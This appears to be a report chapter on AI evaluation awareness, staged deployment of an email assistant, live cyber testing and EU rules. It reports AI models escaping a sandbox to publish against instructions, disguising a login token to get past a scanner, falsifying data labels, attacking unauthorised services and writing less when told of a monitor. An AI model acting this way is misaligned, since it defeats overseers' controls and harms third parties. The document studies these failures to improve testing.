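To measure stated awareness, evaluators usually have a second model read the agent's reasoning and flag any statement that the agent is being tested. The result depends on how strict the second model is. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem told the second model not to count standard phrases such as "I'll help with this task", and to answer "yes" only on clear evidence.

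Stated awareness can increase greatly during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic saw a rise from 20% to 80% while training Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it would be graded during training that was meant only to make it more capable. One plausible explanation is that training consists largely of graded tasks, so a model that works out what the grader checks can earn more reward.

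Apollo also tested Astra before its release and found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. The figure was 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes stated awareness as significantly higher than in earlier models. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's evaluation awareness significant and "not always verbalized".

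A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but it stated that it was in an alignment test in only 1.2% to 26.8% of its runs on such tests, depending on the group.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same gap inside six models whose weights are public. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers wrote 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Subtracting the second list from the first and averaging over the pairs gave them a direction, *v*, that runs from "test" to "real use". They could then score any new prompt *x* by how far its activations, *a*(*x*), lie along that direction:

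*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *v* / |*v*|

In every model, the score from the best layer separated real conversations from test prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention being tested, and the internal score hardly predicted which answers did, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. A strong correlation is harder to find when so few answers mention testing, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one.

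Stated awareness may also become a less useful measure. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that telling Astra about a monitor can make it write disproportionately less. If a later model mentions tests less often, evaluators won't know whether it recognises fewer tests or has stopped writing about them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading, adds that the judge models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

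### Whether it changes what the model does

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* notes that studies have linked models' stated awareness of being tested to more refusals and better safety scores. This link does not show that the awareness caused the refusals. Requests for help with a nerve agent, for example, might make a model both suspect a test and refuse, and the model might have refused just as often without the suspicion.

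A model's behavior also seems to depend on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined how the open model Qwen3-32B answered 55 risky prompts that often led it to mention being tested. The model was more likely to comply when it thought a prompt was testing its abilities than when it thought the prompt was testing its safety. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous.

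OpenAI has a model read the tested agent's reasoning to try to find what caused its behaviour. The company calls it "oversight gaming" when an agent acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that makes the result less meaningful. It acknowledges that this method depends on interpreting what the agent wrote and can't prove the cause.

Researchers get better evidence of whether awareness of a test changes a model's behavior by altering that awareness and repeating the test. One method, steering, uses a direction like the one Heidari and colleagues found. As the model writes, researchers add a multiple of that direction to its activations to strengthen the internal signal that it is being tested, or subtract a multiple to weaken it. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened the signal, models wrote more often that they were being tested. Other steering experiments have changed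 what models do, including how often they comply with harmful requests.

Anthropic weakened the signal in Claude Opus 4.6. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, and had limited effects on other tests, according to results quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing the signal in that model also made it more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

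Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than its test results suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be one of the ways it recognises misuse, in which case it would check real requests in the same way and be just as careful. Thezvi points out that this should not be hard to investigate, because Anthropic could look for the same internal signal in real attempts at misuse. If the signal were just as strong there, the second explanation would be more likely, and suppressing the signal in a test would make the model look worse than it is.

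A small effect may also mean only that the steering was weak. *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic's steering made the model say less about tests but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built to produce a marker whenever it took a task for a test, which let the researchers check their interventions. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the task was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while steering worked less well.

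### Does recognising a test usually matter?

Some evidence suggests that an agent often behaves no differently when it can tell that it is being tested. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby service that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes discussed in its reasoning how this trap was built, yet at its highest reasoning setting it attacked the service in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

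Astra's better results also don't seem to come entirely from recognising tests. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but it also stated more often that it was being tested (in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol). When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had said this, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Astra may have recognised some tests without saying so, which could explain some of the remaining difference.

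These findings are good evidence that a safety test can still be informative when the model recognises it. They are much less useful to an evaluator who has to decide whether a particular model is safe, because they describe models that misbehaved despite suspecting a test or whose behaviour hardly changed. A model that successfully hid its misbehaviour would look well-behaved in the same data.

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often said it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it. Heidari and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined, for a similar reason, to give a verdict on a model's alignment.

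### Belief against fact

An agent can be wrong about its situation in two ways, and each has different consequences.

| | It is in a test | It is in real use |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent believes it is in a test** | It may behave better than it would outside, so a clean result is misleading. It may also behave worse, because it thinks that nobody can be hurt | It may do harm that it would otherwise avoid |
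| **The agent believes it is in real use** | Its conduct is good evidence of what it would do outside | It behaves as it ordinarily does, which is what the evaluator wants to predict |

In some of the 2026 incidents, agents caused harm because they mistook real companies for part of an exercise. Researchers have mostly worried about agents that correctly recognise a test. In its assessment of Astra, AISI notes that other developers' models in those cases had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before they acted, and it thinks Astra might also call a real environment fake and attack it.

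Such mistakes could be common even if a model is very good at recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classed 5.38% of real conversations as tests, or about 54,000 in every million. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 really is a test and the model recognises 99% of those. Of all the conversations it classed as tests, the share that really were would be

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.0538) ≈ 0.018

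or about 2%. A model that behaved recklessly whenever it thought it was in a test would then do so almost entirely with real users. The figure exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had asked the model to decide. In real conversations it stated unprompted that it was in an alignment test only 0.018% of the time. Some of the supposed mistakes were also understandable, since they involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

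An agent may be more likely to mistake a real situation for a test when the stakes are high. If it finds an unguarded set of administrator passwords, it has probably met the same temptation many times in training and testing, nearly always in an invented scenario. More realistic tests could make this worse, because an agent that can't tell a simulated company from a real one has more reason to suspect that a real company is simulated. Evaluators can reduce this danger by also testing how an agent behaves when it is unsure whether a situation is real, and developers can reduce it by training the agent to treat a target as real unless it has strong evidence otherwise.

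### The effect on a clean result

In the invented example of 1,000 candidate agents, the sandbox test caught 140 of the 200 hazardous ones, and a clean result lowered the risk from 20% to about 8%. Now suppose that half of the 140 recognise the test and behave well enough to pass. The test still clears 680 harmless agents, but it misses 130 hazardous ones instead of 60:

130 / (130 + 680) ≈ 16%

A clean result now lowers the risk only from 20% to about 16%. The developer would see clean results rise from 740 to 810 and could easily mistake this for an improvement in the agents.

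The loss depends on two quantities. If a share *r* of the agents that the test would have caught recognise it, and a share *c* of those then behave well enough to pass, the test catches

140 × (1 − *r* × *c*)

If every agent recognises the test but only one in ten changes its behaviour, the test still catches 126, and the risk after a clean result is about 10%. If half recognise it and all of those change their behaviour, the risk is 16%. A test can therefore still be useful when many agents recognise it, but even a moderate rate of recognition can seriously weaken it if those agents change their behaviour.

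Studies of test recognition give only a rough estimate of *r*, and *c* is harder to estimate because researchers have few agents known to be hazardous. If they can suppress the agents' internal signal of being tested, they can repeat a test without it and count how many more agents fail. They can also study model organisms, which are agents deliberately given faults, but those faults may not resemble ones that arise unplanned.

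### Making tests harder to recognise

Evaluators can start by removing the obvious clues, such as the exam format and the file called "solution.py". *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a way to find the clues that remain. The researchers took real tasks that people had given to a model, re-created them in a simulated environment, and compared the real and simulated records of each task. Because the task is the same, any difference in how realistic the records look must come from the environment or from how the agent behaved in it.

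That comparison is useful because a test can have a realistic environment but an implausible task. An agent might find nothing wrong with a perfect copy of Tallowmere's file server but still suspect a test if the first document it opened contained the chief executive's password and a note about secretly dumping waste.

Evaluators can also tell the agent that it is not in a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, this worked much better than telling the model that it was deployed, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. But the statement is false, and models may learn to distrust it. It can also do harm if the boundary fails, though less than telling the agent the opposite, as Anthropic's evaluators did by mistake, because an agent that believes its targets are real has a reason to be careful with them.

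Suppressing the internal signal avoids the need for a convincing story, but it requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. It may also disturb other parts of the model's behaviour. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could degrade a model's performance, and that Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. If a model behaves differently after steering, the evaluator therefore has to check that it still works properly.

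### Replaying real tasks

OpenAI's researchers avoid most of the clues that reveal a test by building their tests from past ChatGPT conversations. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A second model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers use the rate of each kind to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in that way after release.

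GPT-5.2 recognised these replays as tests far less often than it recognised traditional ones. Williams and colleagues measured how often the model classed a conversation as a test, how often it said it was in an alignment test, and how often it reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored. In the replays, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. In traditional alignment tests, the model reasoned about grading or monitoring more than 500 times as often as in real use.

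Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent may run commands that depend on files and services as they were at the time. The researchers used another model to imitate the replies from the agent's tools. When this model had only the basic set-up, a judge comparing a real and a simulated record mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code from the right date, a collection of past tool replies and read-only access to some network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The read-only access reopens a connection to live services, so it needs the same checks as any other route out of a sandbox.

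Astra seems to have been harder to convince that its tasks were real. For its replayed coding tasks, the judge chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time. Astra's rate of stated awareness was 9.6%, almost 13 times the 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so part of the gap may come from Astra's habits rather than flaws in the replay. OpenAI therefore considers the judge's figure more informative, but the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable model might notice clues that Sol misses.

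### Checking the forecast against real use

A test that looks realistic may still give the wrong answer, so the decisive check is to compare its results with records of actual use. Williams and colleagues did this for several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, tests with replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

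The replays were less impressive at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

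Developers have far more of this evidence than outside evaluators do. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from this data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on ordinary chat, but the researchers did not test whether public data would work for agents.

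Replays are also poor at finding rare disasters. If a failure happens once in every 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a million replays is only about 10%. Past conversations also can't include situations that arise only because a new model can do more than its predecessors, and they rarely include ones where a model could attack a stranger's server with the safeguards off. To test for that kind of conduct, evaluators still have to invent the situation, and a capable agent may recognise that it is invented.

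## Moving from simulated tests to real use in stages

Some failures appear only when an agent deals with real people and systems, however good the simulations are. A developer can discover these failures all at once after release, or it can expand the agent's real-world access in stages and decide before each one whether to continue. Drug companies take the gradual approach when they test a drug on a few volunteers before moving to thousands of patients.

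Suppose Tallowmere Freight, until now the target of the tests, becomes a customer. It wants an assistant to read the 300 or so emails it receives each day, look up shipments and reply. The developer could take the assistant through six stages.

| Stage | What the assistant works with | Who is newly exposed | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of known failures | Re-created cases in which earlier agents went wrong | Nobody, if the developer removes private details | A serious old failure happens again and the safeguards miss it |
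| Simulation | Invented staff, customers and emails | Nobody | The assistant leaks data or pays a fraudster |
| Sandboxed use of real tools | The real mail program, with test accounts that can write only to each other | Nobody, if the boundary holds | A message gets out, or the program allows more than the developer intended |
| Observation without the power to act | Tallowmere's real mail, with drafts that nobody sends | Staff and correspondents whose messages the assistant reads | A draft would have done serious harm, or the assistant has a way to send data out |
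| Limited release | A few kinds of real reply, each approved by a clerk | The people who receive the replies | Harm that nobody can undo, or clerks who approve without reading |
| General release with monitoring | All the mail that customers allow it to handle | Every customer and correspondent | A new kind of serious failure, which should send the assistant back to an earlier stage |

### Before any real mail

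The developer begins by testing for failures already found elsewhere. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions EchoLeak, a now-fixed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant expose private data without the user clicking anything. The developer puts a similar email in a simulated mailbox and checks whether the new assistant exposes any private data.

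A single replay is no stronger evidence than any other single run. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack in the original incident, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns Anthropic later started from points in the transcript, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Replays also cover only known failures. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of its 2026 incidents. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, but it has now added one to its tests.

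In a simulation, the developer can try combinations of events that don't appear in any records. One model can play Tallowmere's finance director demanding an urgent payment while another plays a furious customer, and the developer can repeat the scenario a thousand times. The runs show which failures are possible, but they are a less reliable guide to how often those failures would happen in real use. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models misbehaved in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

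The developer then replaces the imitation mail program with the real one to check whether it behaves the same way. The real program may suggest a customer's address when the assistant is writing to a colleague, or its permission to "manage drafts" may also allow the assistant to delete them.

These tests should include long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that often kept trying to get round restrictions where earlier models had stopped. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published on GitHub. Tallowmere's assistant will also face conflicting instructions whenever a customer asks for something that company policy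 forbids.

### Real mail without the power to reply

During the observation stage, the assistant reads Tallowmere's real mail and drafts replies that nobody sends, while the staff continue to answer the mail themselves. The developer can compare each draft with the clerk's reply, including on messages that a test designer might not have thought to write.

This stage already exposes people, because the assistant reads messages from correspondents who may know nothing about the trial. Preventing it from sending email may not be enough to protect them. If it can still load images from web addresses, a malicious email could get it to include private text in an image's address, which would send that text to an attacker.

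In ten working days, the assistant would draft about 3,000 replies. Even if none contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about one in 1,000, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 replies (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). For Tallowmere, that rate would mean on average about three serious errors every two weeks.

The assistant's drafts also don't affect the conversation. If it drafts a refund offer, the customer never sees the offer, and their next email responds to whatever the clerk wrote instead. Observation is therefore good evidence of how the assistant would answer one message, but not of how a whole conversation would have gone.

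### A few real replies

Tallowmere next lets the assistant answer questions about delivery dates. A clerk approves each message, and refunds, attachments and account changes stay switched off. The developer learns how customers react and whether clerks still read each reply after approving 500 good ones.

A limited release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can harm. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 sends one customer's details to another and that the clerks don't notice. The ten days of observation would have missed this fault about 74% of the time. If the developer then released the assistant to 5,000 companies like Tallowmere, and it answered all their mail, the fault would occur about 150 times on the first day. With only 20 companies, it would occur about three times on average in the first working week, with a 95% chance of occurring at least once. A limited release helps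 only if somebody spots the mistake and the developer can quickly switch the assistant off.

During limited use inside the company, OpenAI's long-running model behaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. In one case, it was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner blocked it for using a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while the program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI now monitors whole sequences of actions as well as single ones.

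OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low severity and restored limited access.

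That judgement is open to question. The missed actions included a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines and a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop. OpenAI reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, but it published no figures that outsiders could use to check this.

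### Monitoring after release

Monitoring has to continue after general release, because release brings uses and rare failures that a small trial could not include. Monitoring can take a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

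A monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent it watches. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its past incidents. Those that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. For Tallowmere, a monitor should therefore check where each message went as well as the assistant's explanation for sending it.

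When monitoring reveals a new failure, the developer should add it to the replays used to test the next version. Weidinger and colleagues give a precedent from medicine, where an American database of medical device incidents showed that the failure rates of some devices differed by patients' race. This led to new guidelines on whom to include in earlier stages of testing.

The assistant should also return to earlier stages when it changes. If Tallowmere wants it to issue refunds, the developer can start again with replays and simulations that involve refunds, without repeating every test of delivery questions. If the underlying model is replaced, the assistant may behave differently on any task, so it should go through all the stages again.

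### When a test on a live system can be justified

Testing whether an agent can break into a live system is much more dangerous than having the email assistant do ordinary work with its safeguards on. The closest model is authorised penetration testing, in which human specialists are paid to attack a system. Besides listing the machines, the contract usually sets the dates, forbids some methods, such as taking a service offline, and names someone who can stop the test. Without the owner's permission, the same work would be a crime in many countries. If the server belongs to a cloud provider, the provider's rules also apply.

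An agent may not keep to the list as a professional would, so the evaluator has to enforce it with network controls and have someone watching who can stop the run. Anthropic requires this for tests that need internet access, and works with the outside evaluator to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. This is sensible because the supervision should be shown to work before anyone relies on it.

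The agent's actions should also be reversible, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had published on GitHub, but other people had already read them. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission, and one came from Claude Opus 4.7 while another company was testing it. The information was harmless in this case, but if the model had published a customer's bank details, OpenAI could not have undone that either.

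Even with all these precautions, the evaluator should run a live test only to answer a question that a closed test can't. The evaluator can use a private copy of Tallowmere's file server to test whether an agent can exploit it, but might need the live server to learn whether Tallowmere's security staff would notice the attack on a busy day. For that test, the evaluator could start with an agent that has already kept to its targets in a closed network, and use a decoy payroll on the live server.

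### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for testing "high-risk" AI systems in real-world conditions before sale. This legal category includes certain uses in areas such as education, recruitment and credit. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the changes that took effect on 27 July 2026.

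A company that wants to run such a test has to submit a plan to the national authority for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. Qualified people have to oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company has to report serious incidents and suspend the test if it can't promptly reduce the danger, and it is liable for any damage.

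Participants must give informed consent beforehand and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

In penetration testing, only the system's owner gives permission. The Act's approach better protects the people whose data the system holds, though it would be hard to apply to an email assistant that receives messages from strangers every day.

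The Act's rules on real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The main requirements for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until then, the testing rules may have limited practical effect, because companies can still sell many of these systems without meeting the requirements that the tests are meant to prepare for.

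Tallowmere's assistant probably falls outside these rules while it only answers questions about deliveries. If it also filtered job applications, it would probably be high-risk, and applicants would have to consent before a real-world test. Data-protection law applies in either case. The Act's list doesn't cover general tests of hacking ability, so its consent rules probably wouldn't have applied to the tests that went wrong in 2026.

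The Act also lets companies test in real-world conditions inside a regulatory sandbox. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, but it is still liable for harm to third parties. The 2026 amendments also let member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft.

### Restricted access and pauses in 2026

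OpenAI released Astra's hacking abilities in stages. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

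The company therefore planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to more people doing defensive work. Other customers would get a more restricted version. When OpenAI tested ways to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to stop the rest, about one request in twelve.

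OpenAI also slowed development after the Hugging Face attack. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when it had put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed the internal and external cyber evaluations it had halted in July. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review or better monitoring. Outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to keep the sandbox offline by default and check this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox,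 and confirm that the task can be solved.

These pauses set the companies back and led to specific changes. But each company set its own conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. Such safety cases could make these decisions easier to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

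For Tallowmere, the developer might argue that the assistant is safe enough to answer delivery questions if a clerk approves each reply, and support this with results from the earlier stages. The developer would need a new argument before the assistant could handle refunds. A safety case for a training run has to come earlier than one for deployment and rest mostly on containment and monitoring, because nobody can yet test the finished model. In either case, a developer that both writes and accepts the argument has an interest in accepting it, so an outside reviewer would make the argument more credible.

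### How much live exposure is worth the risk?

Some people would keep all high-risk tests off live networks. Anthropic now does this by default for cyber evaluations, and AISI kept the internet off in the GPT-6.2 Astra tests it published in December. Closed tests can reveal a great deal without anyone attacking a stranger's computer. In them, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. But testers who take this approach will underestimate some agents and miss some failures, which customers may then be the first to encounter.

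Others think some supervised exposure is necessary because closed tests miss too much. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and the behaviour of its long-running model is good evidence for this. AISI also saw more severe behaviour in its connected runs than it had expected. With supervised exposure, however, an outsider may be harmed before a supervisor can react, and some of the harm may be permanent.

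The two positions often concern different kinds of test, so they conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's evidence comes mainly from its own staff using a model for real work under monitoring. That evidence supports a limited release of an email assistant, but it doesn't show that a hacking agent with its safeguards off needs the open internet. Safeguards seem to make a large difference. OpenAI believes its product safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In these tests, the companies assessed their own products after they knew what had happened.

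The hardest question is whether an agent would attack a target it firmly believed was real. A simulation may not settle this because the agent may recognise that it is in one, and a test against a stranger's machine could cause the harm the evaluator wants to prevent. An evaluator could instead put its own decoy machines on the public internet and use a gateway to block the agent from every other address. The target would then be a live machine whose owner had agreed to the attack. The agent might still become suspicious when it found it could reach nothing else, and strangers would be exposed if the gateway failed.
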